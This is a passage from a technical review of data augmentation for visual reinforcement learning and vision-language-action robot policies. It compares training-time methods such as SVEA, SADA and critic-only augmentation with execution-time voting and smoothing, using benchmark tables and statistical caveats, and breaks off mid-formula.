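$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-q_t\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(\tau(s_t,\nu),a_t)-q_t\big)^2$$

The actor trains only on clean images. It benefits from augmentation indirectly because it shares the critic's encoder, the layers that turn an image into a list of features. If the encoder gives a recoloured image the same features as the original, an actor that has learned to act on those features will handle both.

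Hansen and colleagues trained policies on five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies such as a walker and a cart-pole. Each task looked the same throughout training, but for testing they changed the colours at random or replaced the background with a video. The table shows the average scores, out of 1,000, over the five tasks.

| Training | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
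|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only | 603 | 578 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with overlays | 889 | 848 |

The two versions of SVEA did equally well on new colours, but the one trained with overlaid photographs did much better on video backgrounds, which resemble those photographs more closely than the new colours do.

Hansen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a cube to a mark and compared SVEA with careless augmentation, using random convolution for both. Without strong augmentation, the arm succeeded in 76% of attempts in the training scene and 26% in scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. Careless augmentation reduced these rates to 13% and 12%. With SVEA they were 72% and 48%.

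**SADA** addresses a weakness in SVEA. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SVEA's encoder can learn to ignore colour but not position. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so its features move when the image shifts or rotates, and SVEA's actor never trains on these moved features. Even with colour changes, the critic's later layers, which the actor does not share, may absorb some of the difference.

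SADA has the actor choose actions from both clean and augmented images, while the critic scores those actions using only the clean image. Almuzairee and colleagues trained policies on six DeepMind Control tasks with a mixture of strong shifts, rotations, random convolutions and overlays, using five training runs per method. They averaged the scores over 12 kinds of altered scenes.

| Training | Shifted or rotated scenes | New colours or video backgrounds | All |
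|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only | 184 | 322 | 253 |
| Strong augmentation everywhere | 217 | 246 | 231 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 | 380 |
| SADA without critic augmentation | 655 | 432 | 543 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 | 674 |

On shifted and rotated scenes, SVEA barely improved on training with small shifts alone, while SADA scored almost three times as high. But SADA had trained on the same kinds of change used in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds. SADA also did worse than small shifts alone in one case, the running task with mild colour changes, where it scored 252 against 341.

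### The critic-only result for vision-language-action models

All these results, from 2020 to 2024, come from small networks that each learned one task from scratch. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. Developers usually train them on human demonstrations and sometimes continue with reinforcement learning (post-training).

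Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, tested which part of the learning algorithm should receive augmented images. They trained two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, in simulation on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten tabletop tasks. Each model started from a version trained on demonstrations, then went through 300 rounds of PPO with 512 episodes per round, or about 154,000 episodes in all. Both models produce actions by refining random noise in a few steps. Grooten and Vanschoren made one of those steps random during training, which gives PPO the action probabilities it requires.

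They froze the large vision-language part of each model and trained only the part that produces actions, along with a new critic. The models always saw clean pictures while they practised, and the altered ones appeared only in the updates. An overlay mixed each camera picture o with a random photograph m:

$$\tilde{o} = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,m$$

The strength α was normally 0.5, so half of the blended image came from the photograph. The alternative augmentation randomly shifted the 224-pixel-wide image by up to 10 pixels. In critic-only augmentation, the critic learned from both the clean and the altered image, while the actor learned only from the clean one.

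The test used 1,662 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes textures, lighting, object layout, camera position and sensor noise. Each model attempted every task once. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the average weights the five kinds of change equally.

| Post-training | Unaltered tasks | Textures | Lighting | Layout | Camera | Sensor noise | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
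| **π0.5** | | | | | | | |
| Demonstrations only | 78.8 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 56.7 |
| PPO, clean pictures only | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 92.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 | 73.9 |
| Overlay, actor and critic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Overlay, actor only | 11.0 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Overlay, critic only | 98.0 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 55.1 | 67.8 | 81.7 |
| Shift, critic only | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 78.9 |
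| **GR00T N1.5** | | | | | | | |
| Demonstrations only | 42.0 | 41.2 | 31.5 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 27.0 |
| PPO, clean pictures only | 95.4 | 90.4 | 87.7 | 62.3 | 39.4 | 50.4 | 66.0 |
| Overlay, actor and critic | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Overlay, actor only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Overlay, critic only | 97.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 59.3 | 66.0 |
| Shift, critic only | 96.4 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 76.0 |

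Most of the improvement over the starting models came from PPO itself, which raised π0.5's average by 17 points and GR00T's by 39. The best critic-only augmentation added another 8 points for π0.5 and 10 for GR00T.

Augmenting the actor's input made both models' performance collapse. Grooten and Vanschoren present this as the opposite of SADA's result, but the two experiments used different algorithms. In their runs, PPO divided the probability of an action given an altered picture by its recorded probability given the clean one, a mismatch that Raileanu and colleagues described in 2020. SADA builds on SAC, whose actor update doesn't use that ratio. The training records are consistent with the mismatch causing the collapse, because PPO clipped far more of its updates when the actor received altered pictures. Grooten and Vanschoren did not test a DrAC-style penalty, and they augmented the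 actor only with half-strength overlays, so a VLA's actor might still benefit from gentler or better-designed augmentation.

The gains again depended on the kind of alteration. For π0.5, about 70% of the overlay's total gain came from better success under sensor noise. Success with altered textures, lighting and layouts rose by a point or less each, but all three were already above 92%, which left little room for improvement. Shifts helped GR00T most with new camera positions (19 points) and layouts (15 points). The overlay improved GR00T's success under sensor noise by 9 points, but losses with new camera positions (5 points) and new textures (3 points) cancelled out the gain. Combining overlays and shifts gave average success rates of 75.9% for π0.5 and 69.0% for GR00T, both lower than with the better method alone.

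Overlay strength mattered less. For π0.5, the average was 77.0% at α = 0.1, 81.7% at 0.5 and 76.6% at 0.9, which left only a tenth of the robot's view.

It is unclear why altering only the critic's images helps an actor that never sees them. SVEA's explanation does not apply, because the shared visual layers were frozen. Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that the critic learns to assign similar values to altered and clean scenes, and so gives the actor more reliable estimates of which actions were better than expected, but they did not test this separately. The augmented π0.5 also did better on unaltered tasks, so it may simply have learned the tasks more thoroughly.

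A larger uncertainty is that Grooten and Vanschoren trained each configuration only once. Repeating the test on a trained model changed its average by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T, but that does not show how much a second training run would differ. After 200 of the 300 rounds, the π0.5 run without augmentation was ahead by as much as 12 points on camera changes and sensor noise, and the augmented run overtook it only in the last quarter. All seven critic-only runs with π0.5 finished above the run without augmentation, but this is weaker evidence than seven independent comparisons because they all share that one comparison run. If augmentation had no effect, that run would still finish last of the eight by chance one time in eight. The evidence for the collapse is much stronger, since it happened in all four runs with an augmented actor.

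### Changing the network instead

Developers can instead build a network that filters out disturbances, so that they do not have to predict them. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with VLA-Adapter, a small VLA with 0.5 billion parameters that learns from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. The paper found that much of the damage from noise occurred in the projector, the layers that pass visual features to the language model.

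StableVLA uses a filter that measures how strongly each pair of features varies together across the picture. Features of a real object tend to vary together, while random noise does not, so a learned gate gives weakly related features less weight. The filter also removes fine detail that a robot needs for precise movements, so StableVLA keeps the ordinary projector and adds the filtered features to its output.

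Fu and colleagues tested the models on four sets of LIBERO tasks with 18 or 19 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression. None of these corruptions appeared in training, although the developers used mild cropping and colour changes. The table shows success rates averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Parameters | Clean pictures | Severity 3 of 5 | Severity 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
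| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 billion | 96% | 77% | 40% |
| StableVLA | 0.5 billion | 97% | 89% | 67% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 96% | 86% | 59% |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 97% | 87% | 63% |

The new projector raised success under the worst damage by 27 percentage points without any loss on clean pictures. It helped much less on CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts five subtasks in a row in an unfamiliar environment. Under the worst damage, StableVLA completed an average of 1.51 subtasks and VLA-Adapter 1.44, while both completed more than 4 on clean pictures. Nearly all of this damage is observation noise, so the tests do not measure how well StableVLA would work with a moved camera.

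Fu and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real two-armed robot, with ten attempts per task in each condition. They added noise and blur to the images digitally, and put oil or a plastic cover on the camera lens. They report the drop in each model's success rate, which was smallest for StableVLA. The models rank differently by actual success rate, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Clean | Digital noise | Digital blur | Oil on the lens | Plastic cover |
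|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 58% | 8% | 23% | 35% | 20% |
| StableVLA | 60% | 33% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 83% | 21% | 57% | 63% | 53% |

StableVLA was far better than VLA-Adapter in every damaged condition. But π0.5, which is six times larger and had much more pretraining, started from a higher success rate and stayed ahead of StableVLA in every condition except digital noise. With the plastic cover, its lead was small: it succeeded in 21 of 40 attempts, compared with 19 of 40 for StableVLA.

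## How does augmentation at execution time work?

Execution-time augmentation leaves the trained policy unchanged, unlike the defences described so far, which change its training or network architecture. It runs the policy on several altered copies of each observation and combines the outputs. This can remove mistakes that the policy makes only in small, isolated ranges of observations. It cannot correct a wrong sensor reading, and it sometimes removes a necessary action.

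### The algorithm

At every time step, the control program goes through the same loop:

1. It receives an observation y.
2. It makes K altered copies, y + δ₁ to y + δ_K, for example by adding random noise.
3. It runs the unchanged policy on each copy.
4. It combines the K outputs into one action.
5. The system carries out this action, and the next observation arrives.

In Dai's version for the lander, the program adds uniform noise to each reading and keeps every altered reading within the range that occurred in training, so no copy puts the craft below ground. It then takes the action chosen most often across the copies. If actions tie, it adds up each action's Q-values over all the copies and takes the action with the highest total.

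Dai also varies the number of copies with S, the reward collected so far in the episode:

$$K = \min\left(3 + \lfloor S/50 \rfloor,\; 7\right)$$

A landing that has earned 120 points gets five copies. This rule is questionable because it gives the fewest copies to the landings that are going worst.

Mirrored images need extra care, as they do in training. The program has to swap left and right in the resulting action before combining it with the others.

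### Origin in image classification

The idea comes from image recognition. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut five patches from each picture, added their mirror images, and averaged their network's predictions for the ten versions. An object that one patch cuts in half may be complete in another. This became a standard way to evaluate image classifiers, according to *Greedy Policy Search* (Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020). *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) still uses this approach, averaging a model's probabilities for each next word over altered versions of a picture and question.

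Augmentation at execution time improves average accuracy but also introduces many new mistakes. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) averaged predictions over 30 versions of each picture, using crops, mirror images and slight enlargements. For one common network, a little over a third of the predicted labels that changed went from right to wrong. Some crops of bougainvillea pictures, for example, left out the white stamens that distinguish the flower from others.

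Alterations that work well in training are not necessarily the best at execution. Molchanov and colleagues tested a network trained with a varied set of strong alterations and found that simple crops, mirror images and changes of scale gave better results at test time than the training alterations. They therefore select alterations by measuring which ones improve predictions on labelled pictures. Shanmugam and colleagues use labelled pictures to learn how much weight to give each alteration. A running policy has no labels for the correct action, so a developer would have to compare returns in a simulator instead.

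### Four ways to combine the outputs

| Rule | What the program does | Type of action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Takes the action that most copies lead to | Fixed list | Ignores how much better one action is than another |
| Average Q-value | Averages each action's Q-value, then takes the highest | Fixed list | A few extreme estimates can decide the result |
| Mean action | Averages the actions themselves | Continuous | Can produce an action that suits no copy |
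| Median action | Takes the middle value of each part of the action | Continuous | Can combine parts that do not belong together |

The vote and the average Q-value can disagree. Suppose the lander's network gives the left engine a Q-value of 9 for all three copies, and gives the main engine 10 for two copies but 2 for the third. The vote selects the main engine, but averaging selects the left engine because the main engine's average is only 7.3. Averaging is the better rule if the value of 2 reflects a real risk of crashing, while the vote is better if the 2 is a chance error in the network's estimate.

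For continuous actions, one unusual output can distort the mean. If five copies give torques of 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.21 and −1.00, the mean is −0.04 and the median is 0.20. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) uses the median because outliers affect it less, which makes the estimate steadier when there are few copies.

A robot arm's action has several parts, and the program can combine the actions from different copies part by part or as wholes. Suppose one copy leads to "forward and down, gripper open", another to "forward, gripper closed" and a third to "down, gripper closed". Voting on each part gives "forward and down, gripper closed", an action that none of the copies led to. Voting on whole actions avoids this, but each copy may lead to a different action, leaving no majority.

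Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the two kinds of vote on four robot tasks. The success rate with voting on each part was higher on two tasks, by 22 and 6 percentage points, 20 points lower on a third, and the same on the fourth. Zang and colleagues recommend voting on each part, but these results are too mixed to show which kind of vote is better.

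### When the mean is the worst choice

Averaging a policy's outputs over augmented copies of an observation can produce an unsafe action even when every individual output is safe. For example, a drone flying towards a tree could pass it on either side, and its policy outputs −0.8 to steer left or +0.8 to steer right. If half the copies lead to a left turn and half to a right turn, the mean is 0 and the drone flies into the tree.

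The median has the same problem when the copies split evenly, because it is then usually the average of the two middle values. With an odd number of copies, the median falls on one side. A vote between "left" and "right" also selects one side, but if the split is close, fresh noise may change the winner at every step. The drone could then weave from side to side and still hit the tree. Reusing the same noise values at every step would make such switching less likely.

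Robot developers face a similar problem when they combine predictions over time. The VLA of Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CogACT*, predicts the current action and the next 15, so earlier observations have already produced predictions for the present moment. Li and colleagues average these predictions but give more weight to those that resemble the newest one:

$$w_k = \exp\left(\alpha \cos\theta_k\right)$$

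Here θ_k is the angle between the newest prediction and the one made k steps earlier. The cosine is 1 if the two actions point the same way and −1 if they are opposite.

With their setting of α = 0.1, this does little to solve the drone's problem. Predictions that agree with the newest one get a weight of 1.11, and opposite ones get 0.90. If the newest prediction is a left turn and half of the predictions are right turns, the weighted mean is only −0.08. With α = 3 it would be −0.80, a proper left turn. Two later methods address the same problem differently. *VOTE* (2025) uses a vote to select which predictions to combine, and *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories* (2026) weights predictions by how similar the model's internal representations of the intended behaviour are.

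### The smoothed policy

As the number of copies grows, the randomness in the combined action disappears, and what remains is a new function of the observation, the smoothed policy. For a majority vote, it is

$$\tilde{\pi}(y) = \arg\max_a \; \Pr_{\delta}\big[\pi(y+\delta)=a\big]$$

In words, it picks the action that the original policy π would choose most often if noise δ kept changing the observation y. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, smooth the Q-values instead:

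$$\tilde{\pi}(y) = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[Q(y+\delta,a)\big]$$

A program that uses a finite number of copies, K, can only estimate these functions. Suppose there are two actions and the policy chooses the first for a noisy copy 60% of the time. Five copies then produce the wrong majority 32% of the time, and 101 copies about 2%. A small K therefore adds randomness to the policy's behaviour when the copies are closely divided.

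More noise removes more detail. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more noise makes the Q-values change more gradually with the observation but also narrows the gap between the Q-values of the best two actions. The right level depends on the task. In their Atari experiments, Freeway policies could tolerate noise with a standard deviation as high as 1.0, while 0.01 to 0.03 suited most Pong policies. Smoothing also makes it possible to prove limits on how much observation errors can affect a policy, as a later section explains.

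### Sixteen copies are not sixteen readings

Averaging over copies looks like averaging over repeated measurements, but the two do different things. Suppose a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the program averages 16 independent readings of an unchanged position, the typical error falls to

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{16}} = 0.025$$

Now suppose it has one reading and makes 16 copies, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each. All the copies contain the original sensor error. Averaging them removes most of the added noise but none of that error:

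$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + \frac{0.05^2}{16}} \approx 0.101$$

More copies would reduce this to 0.1 but no lower. If the craft is at 0 and the sensor reads 0.1, the copies spread around 0.1.

For a linear policy, the averaged action is no better than the original one. Such a policy multiplies the observation by a fixed number m and adds a constant b, so the mean of its actions is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[m(y+\delta_i)+b\big] = my+b+m\bar{\delta}$$

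where δ̄ is the average of the added noise. Since δ̄ is zero on average, the expected action is the one that the policy would have taken without any copies. Similarly, if a policy fires the left engine on one side of a single threshold and the right engine on the other, symmetric noise leaves the threshold where it was. A gain is possible only if the policy's output changes unevenly around the observation.

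Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, analyses the mean mathematically. With equal weights and a correct output a*, the squared error of the mean obeys

$$(\bar{a}-a^*)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(a_i-a^*)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(a_i-\bar{a})^2$$

The first term on the right is the average error of the copies, and the second measures how much their outputs differ. The mean is therefore never worse than the average copy, and the improvement is largest when the outputs are accurate but varied.

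This guarantee does not ensure that augmentation reduces error, because the altered copies may give worse actions than the original observation. Suppose the correct torque is 1.0, the original observation gives 0.9, and two altered copies give 0.7 and 0.5. The mean of the three torques is 0.7. Its squared error is 0.09, which is below the three torques' average squared error of 0.117 but nine times the 0.01 without augmentation.

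Kimura also proves that with K copies, the squared error falls to 1/K of the copies' average squared error if their errors average zero and are uncorrelated. However, he points out that outputs of the same model tend to be highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 between errors of equal size, 16 copies reduce the typical error by only 5%, compared with 75% for uncorrelated errors.

Reducing sensor error requires new measurements, from extra sensors or from later time steps. The filter and memory networks described earlier use later measurements, as does the method of Li and colleagues. But older predictions may be out of date if the scene has changed.

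### The same vote can help or harm

Suppose a policy acts on a single sensor reading and chooses the right action everywhere except in a strip of width 0.02, perhaps because training left a flaw in its network. If the true state is in the middle of this strip and the sensor is accurate, the reading also falls in the strip, and the policy chooses the wrong action.

The program now adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A copy stays in the strip only if its noise is between −0.01 and 0.01, which has a probability of about 16%. The other 84% of copies fall outside the strip and lead to the correct action, so a vote over many copies corrects the mistake. Even with five copies, the vote picks the wrong action only about 3% of the time.

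Now suppose the policy is right, and the strip is the one place that needs a different action. The lander might have to fire its main engine within a narrow range of heights just above the ground. Again, only 16% of copies fall in the strip, so the vote almost never selects the main engine, and the craft lands too hard. The vote almost always overrides the policy's action in the strip, whether that action is a flaw or a necessary exception.

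With many copies and two possible actions, the vote removes any isolated strip narrower than about 1.35 times the standard deviation of the noise. Here, that width is 0.07. A wider strip survives at its centre. Averaging Q-values can preserve a narrower strip if the network gives the strip's action a much higher value there. This can preserve an important exception, but it can also preserve a severe mistake.

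### Copies that the policy has never seen

A copy helps only if the policy responds to it sensibly. An image covered in random specks may look unlike any in training, even if a person can easily recognise the scene. Sun and colleagues found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at execution reduced an ordinary DQN's score on Pong from a perfect 21 to −20.8. The policy may then make the same mistake on most copies, which voting cannot correct.

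Copies of numerical readings can be unrealistic too. The lander's leg flags are always 0 or 1, but Dai's formula, applied to all eight readings at a noise level of 4%, could turn a 0 into 0.03. Even if every reading stays within its own range, adding noise to each one separately can produce physically impossible combinations, such as a leg touching the ground while the height reading is well above it.

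Kimura advises using the same alterations in training as at execution, so that the policy has already trained on similar copies. But a policy that has learned to give the same answer on every copy gains little from voting. He cites experiments on image classifiers in which the benefit shrank as training data grew.

### Computing time and repeated errors

Each copy requires another pass through the network. Sun and colleagues measured the time per step for two policies that they had trained to work with added noise:

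| Copies | Pong (images) | Walker (numerical readings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 milliseconds | 1.9 milliseconds |
| 5 | 9.2 milliseconds | 2.2 milliseconds |
| 10 | 10.6 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| 100 | 115.4 milliseconds | 9.4 milliseconds |

A processor can handle many copies at once, so on Walker 100 copies took only five times as long as one. On Pong they took 27 times as long, which left time for fewer than nine decisions a second. Five copies were enough for high clean performance on both tasks.

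Large robot models take longer per pass, which leaves less time for extra passes. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds for each. If one pass takes 15 milliseconds and the processor can't run the copies in parallel, five copies take 75 milliseconds, and the robot acts on an observation that is almost four steps old. This delay can do more damage than the mistakes that voting would remove.

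Zang and colleagues reduce the cost by using more copies only when the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the spread of its probabilities over n possible action tokens, the units from which the model builds an action:

$$U = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i, \qquad K = K_{\max}\, U$$

U is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token and 1 if every token is equally likely. If there are four possible tokens and two of them have a probability of 50% each, U is 0.5 and the program uses half the maximum number of copies. This maximum was set at three. The weakness is that the program uses few copies or none when the model is confident but wrong.

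Errors introduced by smoothing also matter more in control than in image classification, where a wrong label does not affect the next picture. Suppose a policy's engine command equals a reading up to 1, which is full power, and stays at 1 for higher readings. At a reading of exactly 1, the original policy uses full power. With added noise of 0.05, noisy copies of the reading above 1 still give full power, but copies below 1 give less, so the mean command is 0.98. The command is too low every time the craft is in this situation. In the earlier simple model of error growth, where a tenth of any deviation disappears at each step, a constant error builds up to a deviation ten times its size.

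### When to expect a gain

These limits suggest when execution-time augmentation is worth trying. The policy should be jagged near the states it visits, with small pockets of wrong actions surrounded by right ones. The added noise must be wide enough to reach beyond those pockets but narrow enough to preserve the distinctions that the task requires. In the strip example, this means

$$\text{width of mistakes} \;<\; 1.35\,\sigma \;<\; \text{width of necessary exceptions}$$

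where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. If the mistakes are 0.02 wide and the narrowest necessary exception is 0.2 wide, any σ between about 0.015 and 0.15 works. If the exceptions are narrower than the mistakes, no noise level removes one and keeps the other.

The sensor's own error should also be small. The copies are scattered around the observed state, so if the best action in the true state is different, the vote can pick the best action for the observed state and still be wrong. Adding noise also moves a typical copy further from the true state. If the sensor error and the added noise each have a standard deviation of 0.05, the combined error of each copy has a standard deviation of about 0.07. This may be why Dai's vote helped under weak noise but hurt under strong noise.

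A developer can check part of this before putting the method on a robot. The developer can first record observations from ordinary episodes and count how often the vote would change the action. If it almost never does, the extra computation is wasted. If it often does, the developer can restart the simulator from those states and compare the returns after the original action with the returns after the voted one. Corrected mistakes can be counted separately from new ones, as Shanmugam and colleagues did for images.

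## What have experiments with execution-time augmentation found?

Most finished policies performed worse with execution-time augmentation than without it. The exception was Dai's lander, which improved slightly. Results improved when developers first trained part of the system on the altered copies. Other execution-time methods remove distractions from the observation or add information to it, and some of these helped with the problem they were designed for.

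Few researchers have tested an unchanged policy with and without the extra copies. The table shows five such comparisons, all without added disturbances. Sun and colleagues' scores are shares of the best score in their comparison.

| Experiment | Measure | Original observation only | Several altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai, DQN on the lander | Success rate | 79% | 88% |
| Zang and colleagues, a VLA on 40 robot-arm tasks | Success rate | 71% | 66% |
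| Sun and colleagues, DQN on three Atari games | Average score | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Sun and colleagues, PPO on two simulated robots | Average score | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Ahmed, four robots on a grid | Success rate | 95–97% | About 65% |

Some related work tests something else. *VOTE* combines a robot's predictions from successive time steps, and *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* studies models that answer questions about pictures. For those models, averaging probabilities worked better than a majority vote. Dai and Zang and colleagues both used votes, so averaging might have given them better results.

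### A small gain on the lander

Dai tested one DQN policy design on the lander, using three to seven copies per decision. The table gives average scores with standard deviations, followed by success rates.

| Noise | Score without voting | Score with voting | Success without voting | Success with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230.9 ± 33.2 | 233.6 ± 28.0 | 79% | 88% |
| Weak | 220.6 ± 55.1 | 227.4 ± 50.1 | 82% | 85% |
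| Strong | 170.2 ± 58.4 | 153.6 ± 79.6 | 34% | 26% |

The paper's abstract reports a 4.78% improvement without noise, but the average score rose only 1.2%, from 230.9 to 233.6. The success rate rose much more. If success means reaching the lander's usual threshold of 200 points, voting may have lifted some landings from just below the threshold to just above it. The smaller spread of scores fits this explanation.

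Chance could also account for much of the difference. Without voting, the policy succeeded more often under weak noise than under none, which suggests that the success rates are imprecise. Dai reports whole percentages without stating the number of episodes, which would fit 100 episodes per condition. With 100 episodes, two equally good policies would differ by nine points or more about one time in twelve. Under strong noise, where the loss was eight points, a difference of at least that size would arise by chance more than one time in five.

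Dai reports that voting stops helping above a noise level of 0.04. However, the paper uses two different symbols for this limit, one of which stands for the noise that the program adds to its copies of the observation. If the limit applies to that noise, a developer can add less, but this may not help if the limit applies to noise in the environment, because every copy contains the same sensor error.

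The paper also concludes that increasing the number of copies as the score rises works better than using a fixed number, but it gives no results for a fixed number. The experiment used one environment and one learning algorithm, and the paper reports no repeat of the training, so the results justify little more than further tests of voting.

### Voting on camera images

Zang and colleagues expected voting to help robot arms because they had noticed that OpenVLA, an openly available VLA with 7 billion parameters, sometimes repeats a memorised movement regardless of what is happening. After failing to grasp a bowl, the arm carried on towards the plate where the bowl belonged. It made similar movements even when the researchers hid the bowl from the model. In some cases, the arm went back to the bowl when the researchers altered the camera image.

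Their method, perturbation learning with delayed feedback (PDF), combines voting with a learned correction. OpenVLA gives each possible action token a score, and a small additional network adjusts these scores:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \lambda\, h(f)$$

Here z is the list of original scores, f is the model's internal description of the image and instruction, h is the small network, and λ sets the strength of its correction. After each episode, the program adjusts h to make the actions in that episode more likely if the result was better than a reference value, and less likely otherwise. The original model stays fixed while h trains for 50 episodes before the evaluation. Unlike plain voting, the full method therefore requires practice episodes and information about whether each attempt succeeded.

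Zang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on four sets of ten LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts per task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA alone | 85 | 62 | 81 | 56 |
| Voting only | 80 | 50 | 77 | 56 |
| Correction only | 86 | 67 | 81 | 57 |
| Voting and correction | 89 | 72 | 85 | 59 |

Voting alone lowered the success rate on three sets and made no difference on the fourth. With 500 attempts per version, the 12-point loss on the Object set is too large to be due to chance.

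Results for individual Object tasks varied widely around this average. Voting raised the success rate on one task from 34% to 62% and on another from 64% to 86%. On three others, it cut the rate from 66% to 16%, from 50% to 10% and from 62% to 28%. A vote can override necessary actions as well as mistakes, and these results suggest that either effect can outweigh the other, even on similar tasks with the same model.

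Once the correction was in place, voting added two to five points on each set, possibly because the small network had learned from the altered copies as well as the original images and so could correct the answers the copies produced. In the voting-only version, nothing had prepared the model for those copies. The comparison does not test this explanation directly.

The full method's gain depends on the baseline. In the paper's main comparison, OpenVLA alone scores 64% on Object, 76% on Goal and 53% on Long, somewhat different from the rates in the table above. The average gain is about seven points over these rates and about five points over those in the table.

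Zang and colleagues varied the maximum number of extra copies from zero to four, and performance tended to fall as the limit rose. They still chose a limit of three, which they considered the best compromise. The downward trend is hard to reconcile with the table, in which voting improves on the correction alone.

A limit of three copies also makes the vote less meaningful. The program uses fewer copies when the model is more certain, so it often uses only one or two. With one copy, there are only two votes, and if they differ, the tie-breaking rule determines the action.

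Zang and colleagues also tested the full method on 57 Atari games, using a general-purpose model called JAT. The average score rose from 0.97 to 1.07, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. Four games (*Boxing*, *Time Pilot*, *Atlantis* and *Assault*) account for about a third of that gain.

The reported count of 47 improved Atari games out of 57 is slightly too high. It includes *Montezuma's Revenge*, where both versions scored 0, and two games in which the raw score fell slightly. Even 44 improvements would be very unlikely if the method had no effect. However, the improvement may come mainly from the learned correction, since scores tended to fall as the program used more copies.

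### Policies that never trained for the added noise

Sun and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence on smoothing. They compared ordinary policies without smoothing, the same policies with smoothing added only at execution, and policies trained to work with smoothing. They used DQN on the Atari games *Pong*, *Freeway* and *RoadRunner*, and PPO on two simulated robots, Walker and Hopper.

Each cell below shows the average clean score, then the average score under attack. The DQN attack could change each input by up to 0.05. For PPO, the limit was 0.075, and the second score is the lowest average under four attacks.

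| Policy | No smoothing | Smoothing only at execution | Trained for smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.42 → 0.00 | 0.99 → 0.38 |
| DQN with RADIAL | 0.93 → 0.21 | 0.31 → 0.24 | 0.93 → 0.74 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.87 → 0.13 | 0.78 → 0.14 | 0.93 → 0.23 |
| PPO with SA-Reg | 0.80 → 0.27 | 0.74 → 0.26 | 0.84 → 0.60 |
| PPO with WocaR-RL | 0.90 → 0.34 | 0.87 → 0.28 | 0.75 → 0.53 |

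Smoothing only at execution reduced the DQN policies' clean score by more than half and gave them little or no protection. It could also remove protection that a policy already had. Under an attack limited to 0.02, DQN with RADIAL scored 0.77 without smoothing and 0.28 with it. The noise harmed the PPO policies less, but across all six PPO variants in the study, smoothing lowered the clean score by 0.05 on average and left the worst score under attack almost unchanged.

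A smoothed policy can look robust while playing badly, as happened on *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a road. Three policies with different robust training all averaged 22.2 points after smoothing, compared with 30 to 33 before, and attacks of every tested strength barely changed their scores. The noise probably made them choose the same action almost all the time, so attacks had little effect on their actions, but they also could not avoid the cars.

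The amount of noise may explain some of the damage. On *Pong*, Sun and colleagues added at least three times the noise that suited most of Wu and colleagues' policies, so less noise might have preserved more of the clean score. On *Freeway*, however, Sun and colleagues added much less noise than Wu and colleagues' policies could tolerate, so the policy itself also matters.

Ahmed found a similar loss, about 30 percentage points, in his grid experiments. The type of observation may have contributed to this loss. Each robot's view of the grid contains only zeros and ones, which mark obstacles, other robots and the direction of the goal. Adding Gaussian noise produces fractions that never occur on a real grid.

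### Training for the noise

Sun and colleagues repaired much of the damage in two ways. For DQN, they kept the trained network and placed a denoiser in front of it, a second network that learns to reconstruct the clean observation from a noisy copy. They call the combination S-DQN. If y is the clean observation, δ the added noise and D the denoiser, the training loss is

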